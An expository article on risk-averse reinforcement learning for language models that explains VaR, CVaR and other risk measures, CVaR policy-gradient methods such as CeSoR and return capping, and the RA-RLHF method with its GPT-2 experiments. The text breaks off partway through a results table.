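# Risk-averse reinforcement learning for language models: training against the worst responses

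## Average reward, bad tails and how to measure them

Risk-averse reinforcement learning is a family of methods that train a system mainly to improve its worst outcomes, whereas ordinary reinforcement learning trains it to improve the average. Much of the mathematics comes from finance, where investors wanted to know how much a portfolio might lose in a bad month. A chatbot can also have rare but serious failures. It may answer well almost every time but give dangerous medical advice or abusive replies in one conversation out of a thousand. With a million conversations a day, it would produce a thousand such responses daily, even if its answers were good on average.

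Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the usual way of fine-tuning a language model on human judgements, optimises average reward. Risk-averse methods modify this standard approach.

### From human preferences to an average

*Risk-Averse Fine-tuning of Large Language Models* (Chaudhary, Dinesha and colleagues, 2025) divides RLHF into three stages. The first is supervised fine-tuning, in which developers take a model already trained on a large amount of text and train it further on examples of the responses they want. This produces the reference policy, π₀. A "policy" here is the language model treated as a probability distribution π(y | x) over responses y to a prompt x.

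Next comes the reward model, which scores a response, with higher scores for better ones. People see two responses to the same prompt and pick the one they prefer. The Bradley–Terry model, a formula from 1952 for paired comparisons, connects their choices to scores:

P(y₁ preferred to y₂) = exp(r(x, y₁)) / [exp(r(x, y₁)) + exp(r(x, y₂))]

A response that scores 2 points above its rival should win about 88% of the time. Training adjusts the scores r to make people's choices as probable as possible under this formula, which depends only on the difference between the two scores.

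In the last stage the model writes responses to prompts from a dataset, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm such as PPO (proximal policy optimization) shifts probability towards the responses that scored well. The objective is

maximise over π: E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π₀)

E is the average over prompts from the dataset and responses from the policy. The second term is the KL penalty. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence is the average of log[π(y | x) / π₀(y | x)] over the trained policy's own responses. It is zero when the trained policy and the reference policy agree and grows as they diverge, and the weight β sets how strongly the penalty counts. *Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation* (Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) gives the usual reasons for the penalty, which are that it keeps the language fluent and stops the policy from over-optimising an imperfect reward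 model.

Because the divergence is itself an average over responses, one can move it inside the first term and give every response a regularised reward,

G(x, y) = r(x, y) − β log[π(y | x) / π₀(y | x)]

The penalty subtracts 2.3β from the score of a response that has become ten times as likely as it was under the reference policy. Chaudhary and colleagues apply the penalty token by token and adjust β during training, by at most 2% per step at their usual setting. They raise β when the measured divergence exceeds a target and lower it when the divergence is below the target.

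### How an average hides a failure

Suppose now that a second trained model, a cost model, scores how harmful a response is, with higher scores for worse ones. A policy gives a harmless response 99% of the time, at a cost of −1, and a terrible one 1% of the time, at a cost of +50. Its mean cost is

0.99 × (−1) + 0.01 × 50 = −0.49

If the developers require a mean cost of at most 0, the policy passes, although its worst 1% of responses have an average cost of 50. It would still pass if the terrible response had a cost as high as 99, or if the cost stayed at 50 but the response became almost twice as frequent, at up to one response in 51.

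The example is a simplified version of a common criticism in this literature, usually aimed at Safe RLHF, which caps average harm. Chaudhary and colleagues object that good scores can offset bad ones under such a cap, so it never directly limits how often toxic text appears. Liu, Wu and colleagues (2026) make the same objection in *Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models*.

Average reward counts a rare failure in exact proportion to its frequency. If 1% of responses score −50 where they could have scored 0, removing them raises the mean reward by 0.5, which is a decent incentive. A policy that dropped those responses and otherwise copied the reference policy would incur a KL penalty of only about 0.01β. The incentive weakens as the failure becomes rarer. If it occurs once in ten thousand responses, removing it raises the mean reward by only 0.005, and a barely visible improvement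 in the tone of ordinary answers would do the same. Rare failures may also be missing from the samples used for training. A batch of 64 responses has a 53% chance of containing no example of a 1% failure, and a 99.4% chance of containing no example of a failure that occurs once in ten thousand responses. An average-reward objective leaves such failures in place because the incentive to remove them is weak and examples are scarce. A risk-averse objective directly addresses the weak incentive but not the scarcity of examples.

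### Value-at-risk and conditional value-at-risk

The tail of a distribution is its worst part, meaning the lowest rewards or the highest costs. To measure it, one picks a risk level α between 0 and 1, which is the share of worst outcomes to look at. A smaller α is more risk-averse.

Value-at-risk (VaR) is the threshold that marks off this share. For a random reward R,

VaR(α) = the smallest z for which P(R ≤ z) ≥ α

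Conditional value-at-risk (CVaR) is the average of the worst fraction α of outcomes. At α = 1 it is the ordinary mean, and as α shrinks it approaches the worst possible outcome. For costs, where high is bad, the same definition applies to the upper tail. Finance papers often label CVaR by 1 − α instead, so a "95% CVaR" is the CVaR at α = 0.05.

Take ten equally likely rewards:

−8, −3, 0, 1, 1, 2, 2, 3, 4, 5

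Their mean is 0.7. At α = 0.2, the worst share consists of the two lowest values, −8 and −3. VaR is −3, since a fifth of the rewards lie at or below it, and CVaR is (−8 − 3)/2 = −5.5. If the −8 were −80, CVaR would drop to −41.5, but VaR would stay at −3 because it doesn't depend on how far rewards fall below the threshold. *Expected Shortfall* (Acerbi and Tasche, 2001), whose title is another name for CVaR, explains that VaR is the minimum loss in the worst cases, while CVaR is the expected loss in them.

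Their paper also repairs a flaw in the common shorthand "CVaR is the average of everything at or below VaR". The shorthand works for continuous distributions. In the list of ten, at α = 0.25, VaR is 0, and three rewards lie at or below it. Their plain average is −3.67, but that is the average of the worst 30%. The worst 25% contains the −8, the −3 and only half of the 0, which gives

(0.1 × (−8) + 0.1 × (−3) + 0.05 × 0) / 0.25 = −4.4

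With finely graded reward scores the correction is tiny. It matters where many responses share a score, as with a pass-or-fail grader.

The definition has an awkward feature for anyone who wants to optimise it: it seems to require the threshold before one can average what lies beyond. Rockafellar and Uryasev (1999), in *Optimization of Conditional Value-at-Risk*, found a way round this. They worked with losses; for rewards, their formula becomes

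CVaR(α) = max over η of { η − (1/α) · E[(η − R)₊] }

where (η − R)₊ is the shortfall of the reward below η, or zero if there is none. This is the variational form. The number η is a trial threshold. Raising it by one point adds one point directly, but it also deepens the shortfall of every outcome below it, and the formula charges for that at a rate of 1/α. The gain outweighs the charge as long as less than a share α of outcomes lies below η. On the ten rewards at α = 0.2 the expression takes these values:

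| Trial threshold η | Average shortfall | Value of the expression |
|---|---|---|
| −8 | 0 | −8 |
| −5 | 0.3 | −6.5 |
| −3 | 0.5 | −5.5 |
| 0 | 1.1 | −5.5 |
| 1 | 1.4 | −6 |

The maximum is −5.5, the CVaR computed above. Every η from −3 to 0 attains it, and the left end of that range is VaR, so the maximization also finds the threshold. A wrong η can only underestimate CVaR. An algorithm can therefore improve η and the policy together in small steps, and it needs only samples to estimate the average shortfall.

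For portfolios, Rockafellar and Uryasev could guarantee that the joint search has no false optima, provided that losses are a convex (bowl-shaped) function of the decision and the constraints on the decision are also convex. Neural networks have no such guarantee, because their losses are generally not convex in their parameters. Choosing a portfolio also doesn't change the odds of market events, but changing a policy changes the odds of every response, and the gradient has to account for that.

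### The worst reweighting

CVaR can also be described as the lowest average reward that an adversary could produce by changing the probabilities of the outcomes, if no outcome's probability may grow by more than a factor of 1/α. *Risk-Averse Bayes-Adaptive Reinforcement Learning* (2021) gives this as the dual form of the definition.

In the list of ten, α = 0.2 lets the adversary multiply each probability by up to 5. It raises the probabilities of −8 and −3 from 0.1 to 0.5 each, which leaves none for the other rewards, so the mean is −5.5. At α = 0.25 the factor is 4, so the two worst rewards get 0.4 each and the remaining 0.2 goes to the reward of 0, for a mean of −4.4. The reward of 0 gets half the maximum of 0.4, so the half-counted outcome that Acerbi and Tasche's correction requires appears without special treatment.

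In this view, training on CVaR prepares a model for conditions in which bad outcomes are up to 1/α times as common as in the training data. That is attractive if one distrusts the data. But the same factor also multiplies errors in the scores. At α = 0.01, a harmless response that the reward model wrongly places in the tail can count a hundred times as much as it would in an ordinary average. *Robust Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning from Corrupted Human Feedback* (2026) proposes a CVaR method for settings where someone has tampered with the preference labels, and notes that earlier theory for CVaR with human feedback assumed untampered comparisons.

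### Coherence, and a softer alternative

CVaR is one of many ways to turn a distribution into a single figure for risk. Artzner, Delbaen and colleagues (1999), in *Coherent Measures of Risk*, proposed four properties that a sensible measure should have and called the measures that have them "coherent". In terms of costs, the properties are:

- Monotonicity: if one option costs at least as much as another in every case, its risk is at least as high.
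- Translation invariance: adding a fixed amount to every cost adds that amount to the risk.
- Positive homogeneity: doubling every cost doubles the risk.
- Subadditivity: the risk of two costs taken together is at most the sum of their separate risks.

VaR violates the last of these. Take the policy from the earlier example, with a 1% chance of a cost of 50 and otherwise a cost of −1, and set α to 1.5%. For a single response, VaR is −1, because the chance of a cost of 50 is less than α. For the total cost of two independent responses, the chance of at least one such outcome is 1.99%, which is more than α, so VaR rises to 49, well above the sum of the two separate VaRs, −2. CVaR satisfies the property in this example, since it is 33 for each response and about 49.3 for the pair, less than the sum of 66. Because of such failures, Acerbi and Tasche refused to call VaR a risk measure at all and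 compared using it to measuring temperature with a barometer.

How much of this matters for a chatbot is debatable. Subadditivity is about diversification, and a chatbot's responses aren't held as a portfolio, though their harms can add up over a long session. The more serious defect here looks to be that VaR doesn't measure how bad the responses in the tail are. A developer who trained on VaR alone could leave the worst responses as vile as before, as long as they stayed rarer than α.

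Coherence has one benefit unrelated to portfolios. A risk measure is coherent exactly when it equals the mean under the worst reweighting from some suitable set. *Policy Gradient for Coherent Risk Measures* (Tamar, Chow and colleagues, 2015) builds on this theorem. For CVaR, the set excludes any reweighting that multiplies an outcome's probability by more than 1/α. Other sets give other coherent measures, including the spectral risk measures, which weight all the quantiles of a distribution and give worse ones at least as much weight as better ones.

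Entropic risk replaces the cap with a charge. For rewards, and with a risk-aversion parameter λ greater than 0, it is

−(1/λ) · log E[exp(−λR)]

The exponential makes low rewards dominate the average inside the logarithm. As λ approaches zero, the result approaches the mean, and as λ grows, it approaches the worst outcome. In the reweighting view, the adversary can now multiply probabilities by any factor but incurs a penalty of 1/λ times the KL divergence between the new distribution and the old one. The RLHF penalty uses the same divergence. For the ten rewards, entropic risk is −0.04 at λ = 0.1 and −5.70 at λ = 1.

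Unlike CVaR, it has no cutoff, so every response contributes. But it is not coherent, because it fails positive homogeneity. Doubling all ten rewards while keeping λ = 0.1 moves the figure from −0.04 to −1.92, whereas a coherent measure would move to −0.08. Anyone who rescales the reward model's scores therefore also changes the degree of risk aversion unless they adjust λ to match, but CVaR's α keeps its meaning on any scale.

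### Whose worst responses?

All of these measures need a distribution of outcomes, and a language model has more than one because both the prompt and the sampled response are random. The pooled tail is the worst share α of all responses across all prompts. The per-prompt tail takes the worst share α of responses to each prompt separately and then averages over prompts. The two measures can differ sharply on whether a change to a policy is an improvement.

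In a simple example, two prompts are equally common and α is 0.1. One is ordinary, and 90% of its responses get a reward of +2 while the other 10% get −2. The other is hostile, and all of its responses get −3.

Half of all outcomes are −3, so the worst tenth of the pool are all responses to the hostile prompt, and the pooled CVaR is −3. When each prompt is measured separately, the worst tenth averages −2 for the ordinary prompt and −3 for the hostile one, and the mean of the two is −2.5. The table also shows two possible improvements, the second of which raises every response to the hostile prompt to −1.

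| Policy | Mean reward | Pooled CVaR | Per-prompt CVaR |
|---|---|---|---|
| As described | −0.7 | −3 | −2.5 |
| Ordinary prompt always yields +2 | −0.5 | −3 | −0.5 |
| Hostile prompt always yields −1 | 0.3 | −1.5 | −1.5 |

Removing the ordinary prompt's failures raises the per-prompt CVaR by two points but doesn't change the pooled CVaR. Improving responses to the hostile prompt raises both, and raises the pooled CVaR more. If no available response to the hostile prompt can score above −3, the pooled CVaR cannot rise, and training on it does not reward improvements elsewhere.

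The reweighting view explains the gap. With a pooled tail, the adversary can make both bad responses and hard prompts more common. With a per-prompt tail, the mix of prompts is fixed, so the adversary can only make bad responses more common. Because the adversary has fewer options, the per-prompt CVaR is always at least as high as the pooled one. A developer who expects far more hostile users after release than the dataset contains has a reason to prefer the pooled tail. The per-prompt tail suits a developer who wants to remove occasional bad answers to any prompt, including innocent questions.

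The pooled version has a problem when the scores come from a reward model. The Bradley–Terry formula uses only differences between scores for the same prompt, so adding 5 points to every response to the hostile prompt would fit the human choices just as well. The hostile prompt would then score +2, the pooled tail would contain the ordinary prompt's failures, and training would shift to reducing them, although nobody's preferences had changed. The per-prompt CVaR would rise by 2.5 for every policy, so the ranking of policies would stay the same. In practice, a single network scores all prompts and its offsets between them are unlikely to be extreme, but the preference data do not determine them. A classifier that rates the toxicity of any text on one scale avoids this problem.

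Estimating the per-prompt tail requires many samples. It takes about ten responses to a prompt to see even one from the worst tenth, and about a hundred at α = 0.01. A pooled tail can be estimated with one response per prompt.

The literature does not always distinguish a pooled tail from a per-prompt one. Chaudhary and colleagues generate a batch of responses to different prompts and update the policy on the lowest-scoring ones, which form a pooled tail. Chittepu and colleagues likewise define their cost distribution over prompts and responses together. Liu and colleagues compute a CVaR for each prompt and average the results. They describe Chaudhary and colleagues' method as having the same objective, although its algorithm ranks responses across prompts. Two papers can therefore both report a "CVaR at α = 0.1" for quantities that differ as much as the −3 and the −0.5 in the table's middle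 row.

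## CVaR policy gradients before language models

Researchers first developed methods for training on CVaR in games, mazes and simulated robots. In those settings, an episode is one complete run, such as a full game of Tetris, and the return is the total reward collected in it. The return takes the place of a response's reward in the definitions above.

### The sampled gradient

An ordinary policy gradient works by trial and error. The policy plays a batch of episodes, and for each one the algorithm computes ∇ log π, the direction in which to move the policy's parameters to make that episode more likely. It moves along this direction for good episodes and against it for bad ones. Tamar, Glassner and Mannor (2014), in *Optimizing the CVaR via Sampling*, adapted the procedure to CVaR. Their algorithm sorts the N returns in a batch, takes the one in position αN (rounded up) as the threshold v,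 and ignores every episode above it. Each remaining episode gets a weight equal to its return minus v:

∇CVaR(α) ≈ (1/αN) · Σ (Rᵢ − v) · ∇ log π(episode i), summed over episodes with Rᵢ ≤ v

For the ten returns used earlier (−8, −3, 0, 1, 1, 2, 2, 3, 4 and 5) and α = 0.2, the threshold is the second-lowest return, −3. The −8 episode gets a weight of −5, which the factor 1/αN halves to −2.5. The −3 episode gets a weight of zero because its return equals the threshold. So only one of the ten episodes changes the policy, and the update makes that episode less likely.

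The table compares this with two alternatives for four of the ten episodes. Each figure is the multiplier on the episode's ∇ log π. The ordinary gradient subtracts the batch mean of 0.7, a common way to reduce noise.

| Return | Ordinary gradient | CVaR gradient | Worst fifth, nothing subtracted |
|---|---|---|---|
| −8 | −0.87 | −2.5 | −4 |
| −3 | −0.37 | 0 | −1.5 |
| 0 | −0.07 | 0 | 0 |
| 5 | +0.43 | 0 | 0 |

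The last column comes from keeping only the worst episodes and running an ordinary policy gradient on them. Tamar and colleagues show that this shortcut is wrong and that its error can be arbitrarily large. If every return were 100 points higher, the multipliers in the last column would become +46 and +48.5, and the update would make the two worst episodes more likely. The CVaR column wouldn't change. Adding a constant to every return doesn't change an ordinary policy gradient on average, but it can once the algorithm has discarded the upper part of the distribution.

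The variational form of CVaR explains why the right constant is the threshold. At the trial threshold η that maximizes this form, a small change in η has no first-order effect on its value, so one can hold η fixed and differentiate only the average shortfall with respect to the policy. The result is the formula above with η in place of v. Luo, Pan and colleagues (2024) also note in *A Simple Mixture Policy Parameterization for Improving Sample Efficiency of CVaR Optimization* that this approach gives a similar update.

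A threshold estimated from a finite batch is biased, and so is the gradient. Tamar and colleagues prove that the gradient's bias shrinks at least as fast as 1/√N, where N is the number of samples in the batch, and that repeated updates converge to a local optimum if the batches slowly grow.

The experiments used Tetris, with the scoring changed to encourage risk. Clearing one line earned 1 point, but clearing four at once earned 16, so a player could either take small safe gains or build a tall stack and wait for the right piece. With α = 0.05 and 1,000 games per update, CVaR training produced better results in the worst games than ordinary training, but a lower average score. The main difference between the two controllers was that the CVaR controller avoided "wells" more, which are deep one-column gaps that score highly when filled but raise the stack.

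### Wasted samples and unseen successes

At α = 0.05, the algorithm discards 95% of the episodes it generates. Tamar and colleagues were aware of this problem. In a second Tetris experiment, they used α = 0.01 and 200 games per update, which leaves two games in the tail, one of which sets the threshold. Importance sampling, which draws episodes from a different distribution and reweights them to compensate, more than doubled the speed of convergence.

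*Efficient Risk-Averse Reinforcement Learning* (Greenberg, Chow and colleagues, 2022) describes a further difficulty, which later papers call blindness to success. CVaR training discards the episodes with the highest returns, so the policy cannot learn from them, whether they went well by luck or because the policy happened to take good actions. Greenberg and colleagues prove that under certain conditions this creates a local-optimum barrier, where training stalls although better policies exist.

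A maze that Luo and colleagues adapted from Greenberg and colleagues' work illustrates this. The agent loses 1 point per step and earns 10 for reaching the goal, and an episode stops after 100 steps. The shortest path crosses a red cell whose reward includes random noise with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 30. A longer path of 11 steps avoids the cell. The longer path has a slightly lower average return, but its return in the worst tenth of episodes is much higher, because the worst tenth of draws from the noise average about −53.

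An untrained policy mostly wanders until time runs out, for a return of −100. Luo and colleagues used α = 0.1 and 50 episodes per update, so the tail is the five episodes with the lowest returns. If all five returned −100, the threshold is also −100, so every weight is zero and the policy doesn't change. An episode that happened to reach the goal by the safe path would be among the 45 discarded. In their experiment, the standard CVaR gradient never learned a reasonable policy for this small six-by-six maze.

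### CeSoR

Greenberg and colleagues' algorithm, CeSoR (short for cross-entropy soft risk), changes two things about the standard method.

"Soft risk" is a schedule that starts training with α close to 1, where CVaR is almost the ordinary mean, and gradually lowers α to its target. With 100 episodes per update and a target of 0.05, the first updates use nearly the whole batch and the last ones use only the five worst episodes. In the maze, the policy can therefore learn that the goal is worth reaching before it has to learn which route is safe.

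A drawback of the schedule is that the policy learns to be risk-neutral while α is high, and may settle on the shortcut through the red cell. The cross-entropy sampler is meant to counter this. It needs an environment in which the experimenter can control at least some of the randomness through a "context", such as whether a guard is present in the maze. The sampler draws contexts from an adjustable distribution and shifts that distribution towards those that led to the lowest returns, so hard conditions appear more often in training than they would naturally.

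Importance weights correct for the distortion. Suppose a guard is present in 5% of real episodes and the sampler has raised this to 50%. In a batch of 100, each of the 50 guarded episodes gets a weight of 0.05/0.5 = 0.1, and each unguarded one gets a weight of 0.95/0.5 = 1.9. The guarded episodes together count as 5 and the rest as 95, which matches their shares of real episodes. But the estimate of what happens when a guard is present is now based on 50 episodes instead of about five.

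A low return can come from bad conditions or bad decisions, and the standard CVaR gradient doesn't distinguish between them. CeSoR uses its sampler to find bad conditions, so the policy can also learn from episodes that went well despite them. Greenberg and colleagues credit the sampler with preserving risk aversion before the schedule reaches the target risk level, and with improving sample efficiency independently of the schedule.

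They tested CeSoR on maze navigation, simulated driving and the allocation of computer servers to incoming requests. Later authors accept that it saves samples but dispute how widely it applies. Luo and colleagues object that experimenters often can't control the environment's dynamics as the sampler requires. Mead, Costen and colleagues (2025), in *Return Capping*, criticise the schedule because training may get stuck at the best risk-neutral policy if it is far from the best CVaR policy.

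### Later remedies for wasted samples

Luo and colleagues change the policy itself. In many tasks, they argue, caution matters only in a few states, as a driver on an empty road has no reason to brake. Their policy is a mixture,

π(a | s) = w(s) · π′(a | s) + (1 − w(s)) · πₙ(a | s)

where a is an action, s a state, πₙ a risk-neutral policy and π′ an adjustable one. The CVaR gradient trains π′ and the weight w, while every stored episode helps to train πₙ. Because the risk-neutral part seeks high returns from the start, the tail is less likely to be a row of identical failures.

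In the maze, the trained weight w was high only near the starting cell, where the two routes diverge. The maze comparison somewhat favors the mixture, because it was given the optimal risk-neutral policy in advance while the standard CVaR gradient started from scratch. The robot simulations are better evidence because the mixture had to learn both parts. In two of them, HalfCheetah and Ant, the reward was noisy on one side of the starting point. The robot trained with the standard gradient hardly moved, whereas the one trained with the mixture learned to walk away from the noisy side. The standard gradient worked well enough on a simpler task, balancing a pendulum.

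Mead and colleagues doubt that risk-neutral and risk-averse behaviour usually coincide over large regions, and they change the returns instead. Their method keeps every episode but replaces any return above a cap C with C. They prove that maximising the average capped return gives a CVaR-optimal policy if C equals the VaR of the best CVaR policy. Nobody knows this VaR in advance, so the algorithm moves the cap slightly towards the current batch's threshold after each update and keeps it at or above a chosen minimum.

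That minimum seems to matter more than reusing episodes. If the cap equals the current policy's threshold, every capped return is the CVaR weight plus a constant, and the constant doesn't affect the average gradient. The expected update then points in the same direction as Tamar and colleagues' update, though it may be less noisy. The algorithm can distinguish between episodes that the standard method treats the same only if the cap is above the current threshold.

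A betting game that Mead and colleagues used as a test environment shows the effect. The player starts with 16 tokens and makes six bets, each with an 80% chance of winning. Staking everything every time gives the highest mean, about 268 tokens, but ends in ruin in 74% of games. At α = 0.2 the tail contains only ruined games, all with the same return, so the standard gradient is zero. A player who never bets keeps 16 tokens. If the minimum cap is slightly above that, ruined and profitable games get different returns, and the policy can learn from the difference. Mead and colleagues report consistently better CVaR than the baselines, including a stronger CVaR baseline that they built on PPO, for the same number of environment steps.

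*Boosting CVaR Policy Optimization with Quantile Gradients* (2026) adds an objective for the quantile. An algorithm can break this objective down step by step, so it can learn from all the data. *Exponential Adaptive Smoothing and Importance Sampling for Optimization of the Conditional Value-at-Risk* (2026) covers CVaR problems in general. It builds on the formulation in which an adversary chooses the worst reweighting of outcomes, and its sampling distribution gradually approaches that reweighting.

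These methods are hard to rank against each other. Luo and colleagues modified their environments to make cautious behaviour easy to recognise, and Mead and colleagues chose environments where the cautious and risk-neutral optima differ substantially. Such environments are sensible for checking whether a method works at all, but they are less useful for estimating how much it would help on a task that nobody designed around a risky shortcut.

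### What carries over to language models

A language model's response can also be treated as an episode. The prompt is the starting state, each token is an action, and the next state is the text so far with that token added. Unless the model uses tools or converses with a user, nothing random happens between tokens, so the environment's randomness comes mainly from the choice of prompt.

The sampled gradient applies to language models almost unchanged. It requires the probabilities that the policy gave to its own tokens, but not the probabilities of the prompts. With 64 responses to different prompts and α = 0.05, the threshold is the fourth-lowest reward, and only the three responses with lower rewards contribute to the gradient.

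Tamar and colleagues' derivation assumes that the reward doesn't depend directly on the policy's parameters, but a KL penalty violates this assumption because the regularised reward G contains log π. The extra gradient term this creates cancels out in an average over all responses but not in an average over the tail, so the correct weight for a response in the tail is G − v − β.

Blindness to success is probably a smaller problem for language models than in the maze, because a model that has had supervised fine-tuning already answers most prompts acceptably. Pass-or-fail graders are an exception. If 30% of responses fail and α is 0.1, the worst 10% are all failures with the same score, so the gradient is zero. At α = 0.5, the threshold would be a pass, and every failure would contribute to the gradient. A schedule that starts with a large α and lowers it avoids the zero gradient as long as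 the failure rate falls fast enough to stay below α. The schedule is easy to implement because it changes only how many responses each update keeps. Chaudhary and colleagues use one for text.

Capping is just as easy to apply to reward-model scores. But a single cap for all prompts would have the same weakness as the pooled tail, because preference data do not determine the offsets between different prompts' scores. The mixture policy looks less convenient because it would require running two models for every token. Luo and colleagues also found that plugging in a pre-trained risk-neutral network often led to a suboptimal policy, which is discouraging for language models, where training always starts from a pre-trained model.

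The cross-entropy sampler is in some ways better suited to language models than to robots. The context is the prompt, which developers choose, so Luo and colleagues' objection about control mostly doesn't apply. The importance weight is a prompt's share of the dataset divided by its share of the training batches. Prompts aren't described by a few adjustable numbers, as a guard in a maze is, but a developer could sort them into categories and use the sampler to adjust the proportions.

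Oversampling hard prompts does little, however, for a harmless prompt that gets a terrible answer once in ten thousand tries. The randomness there comes from the policy's own choice of tokens, so finding such answers more often requires sampling responses from a different model, as the RePULSe method does. Importance weights then become unstable, because a response's weight is the product of its tokens' probability ratios. If the other model makes each of 200 tokens 5% more likely, the whole response becomes about 17,000 times as likely, and its weight shrinks by the same factor.

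## RA-RLHF: training on the lowest-scoring responses in each batch

RA-RLHF (risk-averse RLHF) applies the CVaR policy gradient to text. Chaudhary and colleagues kept most of the standard RLHF procedure, but after the reward model scores a batch of responses, their algorithm discards the higher-scoring ones and trains on the rest. The method needs no cost model or new human labels, and sorting the batch adds almost no computing time.

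### One training iteration

Before any reinforcement learning, Chaudhary and colleagues fine-tune the model on positive text only, such as favourable film reviews or non-toxic comments. The fine-tuned model is both the reference policy and the starting point for reinforcement learning. This step is partly a precaution against "blindness to success", in which a model trained on its lowest-scoring responses fails to learn from its good ones.

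Each iteration then has four steps:

1. Draw B prompts from the dataset and generate one response to each.
2. Compute the return of each response.
3. Keep the B₀ responses with the lowest returns.
4. Update the policy with PPO, using only those B₀ responses.

PPO relies on a critic, here an extra output attached to the language model, which predicts how much reward is still to come at each point in a response. The difference between what a token led to and what the critic predicted is the token's advantage, A. If q is the token's probability under the updated policy divided by its probability when the response was generated, PPO maximises the average of

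min( q · A, clip(q, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) · A )

where "clip" holds q within a small range around 1. Tokens with a positive advantage become more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely, but the objective offers no reward for moving a probability beyond the range in one update. The critic and the KL weight β also learn only from the B₀ responses.

The objective is the regularised reward G, which includes the KL penalty. Chaudhary and colleagues chose it so that risk would cover language quality as well as the score. They mention only the reward model when describing the selection step, so it is unclear whether the ranking also includes the penalty.

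### The shrinking batch

At first, RA-RLHF is ordinary RLHF. It trains on every response for i₀ iterations, then reduces B₀ at a constant rate until only a share α remains:

B₀ = ⌈ B · max(α, 1 − K(m − i₀)) ⌉, with K = (1 − α) / (⌈ρM⌉ − i₀)

Here m is the current iteration, M is the total number of iterations, ρ is the fraction of training after which the schedule reaches α, and ⌈ ⌉ means rounding up. Suppose B = 128, α = 0.2, M = 100, ρ = 0.95 and i₀ = 30. Then K = 0.8/65, or about 0.0123, so each iteration after the 30th drops another 1.23% of the batch. At iteration 60 the share kept is 1 − 30 × 0.0123 = 0.63, or the 81 lowest-scoring responses. From iteration 95 the share is 0.2, or 26 responses.

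The same formula gives the schedules for two of the actual experiments, on film reviews (IMDB) and on Wikipedia comments (Jigsaw):

| Iteration | Worked example (M = 100, α = 0.2) | IMDB (M = 194, α = 0.4) | Jigsaw (M = 288, α = 0.2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 128 | 128 | 128 |
| 60 | 81 | 114 | 116 |
| 95 | 26 | 96 | 101 |
| 150 | – | 69 | 78 |
| 185 | – | 52 | 63 |
| 274 | – | – | 26 |

With ρ = 0.95, training uses the stated risk level only for about the last 5% of iterations (ten on IMDB and fifteen on Jigsaw). Over the whole run, the algorithm keeps an average of about 73% of the IMDB responses and 62% of the Jigsaw ones. A label such as "α = 0.2" therefore describes only the end of the schedule, and most of the training is considerably less risk-averse.

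Chaudhary and colleagues took the schedule from CeSoR but left out its cross-entropy sampler, so hard prompts enter the batches only as often as they occur in the dataset. The developer also has to choose α before training. Liu and colleagues, who later re-tested RA-RLHF, object that adjusting the degree of caution afterwards requires training another model.

### What the selection trains on

RA-RLHF ranks responses to different prompts together, so its tail is pooled. On IMDB, training uses 194 batches of 128 prompts, about one pass through the 25,000 training prompts, so the model answers each prompt about once. Without a second response to the same prompt for comparison, the algorithm can't distinguish a low score caused by an unlucky response from one caused by a prompt that nearly always draws bad responses.

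In these datasets, the prompt probably matters more. Half of the IMDB reviews are negative, and a continuation of "This movie was awful" will usually score far below a continuation of a rave. With α = 0.4, continuations of negative reviews could fill the whole tail. The same could happen with toxic texts in Jigsaw, which make up 30% of the training set, since α is 0.2. RA-RLHF may therefore work largely by training more on hard prompts.

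RA-RLHF also departs from the CVaR gradient in a way that Tamar and colleagues warned about. Chaudhary and colleagues quote the correct formula, which subtracts the threshold from each kept return, but use what they call a simplified approach, which keeps the lowest B₀ responses and runs PPO on them. Their implementation "whitens" the advantages, shifting and rescaling them to an average of zero. As a result, there are always some tokens in the kept responses with a positive advantage, although every weight in the CVaR gradient is zero or negative.

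In the earlier example of ten returns, the CVaR gradient gave the −3 response zero weight. If we instead centre the two lowest returns, −8 and −3, on their average of −5.5, the −3 response is 2.5 points above average, so training makes it more likely.

For a hostile prompt, this may be what a developer wants. If every response the model can give falls in the tail, a response scoring −3 is comparatively good, and training should favour it over one scoring −8. But if the −3 went to a bad answer to an easy question that the model usually answers well, training should not encourage that answer. The critic offers some protection, because it trains on full batches for the first 30 iterations and so predicts a higher reward for easy prompts. After that, it trains only on the kept responses, and its predictions for easy prompts may drift downwards. Chaudhary and colleagues don't measure the size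 of this error. Their simplification looks safest where the prompt largely determines the score, and least safe where the model occasionally fails on harmless prompts.

Their tests also avoid the problem of arbitrary offsets between prompts, because the reward models are sentiment and toxicity classifiers.

### Experiments with GPT-2

All the tasks are text continuation. The model receives the beginning of a real text and writes the next few dozen tokens.

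- On IMDB, the prompt is up to 64 tokens of a film review, and the model should continue it with positive sentiment, in up to 48 tokens.
- On Jigsaw, the prompt is up to 8 tokens of a comment from a Wikipedia discussion page, and the model should add up to 32 non-toxic ones.
- On RealToxicityPrompts, a collection of web text, the prompt is up to 32 tokens, and the model should add 32 non-toxic ones.

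The main experiments used GPT-2 in its smallest version, with 117 million parameters, and took under an hour on average for IMDB and Jigsaw. RLHF and RA-RLHF shared all but the last three of these settings:

| Setting | IMDB | Jigsaw |
|---|---|---|
| Learning rate | 1.41 × 10⁻⁵ | 1.41 × 10⁻⁵ |
| Iterations, M | 194 | 288 |
| PPO passes over each batch | 4 | 4 |
| Batch size, B | 128 | 128 |
| Target KL divergence | 6 | 6 |
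| Initial β | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Adjustment rate for β | 0.0128 | 0.0128 |
| Risk level, α | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| Iterations before the batch shrinks, i₀ | 30 | 30 |
| Fraction of training at which α is reached, ρ | 0.95 | 0.95 |

Besides RLHF, the comparison included plain GPT-2, GPT-2 with an instruction such as "generate non-toxic text" added to the prompt, and the supervised fine-tuned model. It also included two methods from other groups. DExperts adjusts token probabilities during generation using a "good" and a "bad" language model, and Quark fine-tunes a model to unlearn undesirable behaviour.

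The next table gives average scores on hard prompts from a random sample of 5,000 test prompts. Higher is better for sentiment and both toxicity columns, and lower is better for perplexity. The figures after ± are standard deviations over three training runs that differ only in their random seed.

| Model | IMDB sentiment | IMDB perplexity | Jigsaw, non-toxicity | RealToxicityPrompts, non-toxicity |
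|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | −2.607 | 43.96 | 0.348 | 1.662 |
| GPT-2 with instruction | −2.595 | – | 0.637 | 1.659 |
| DExperts | −2.635 | – | 0.422 | 1.587 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | −2.465 | 39.64 | 0.532 | 1.152 |
| Quark | −2.008 | – | 1.521 | 2.587 |
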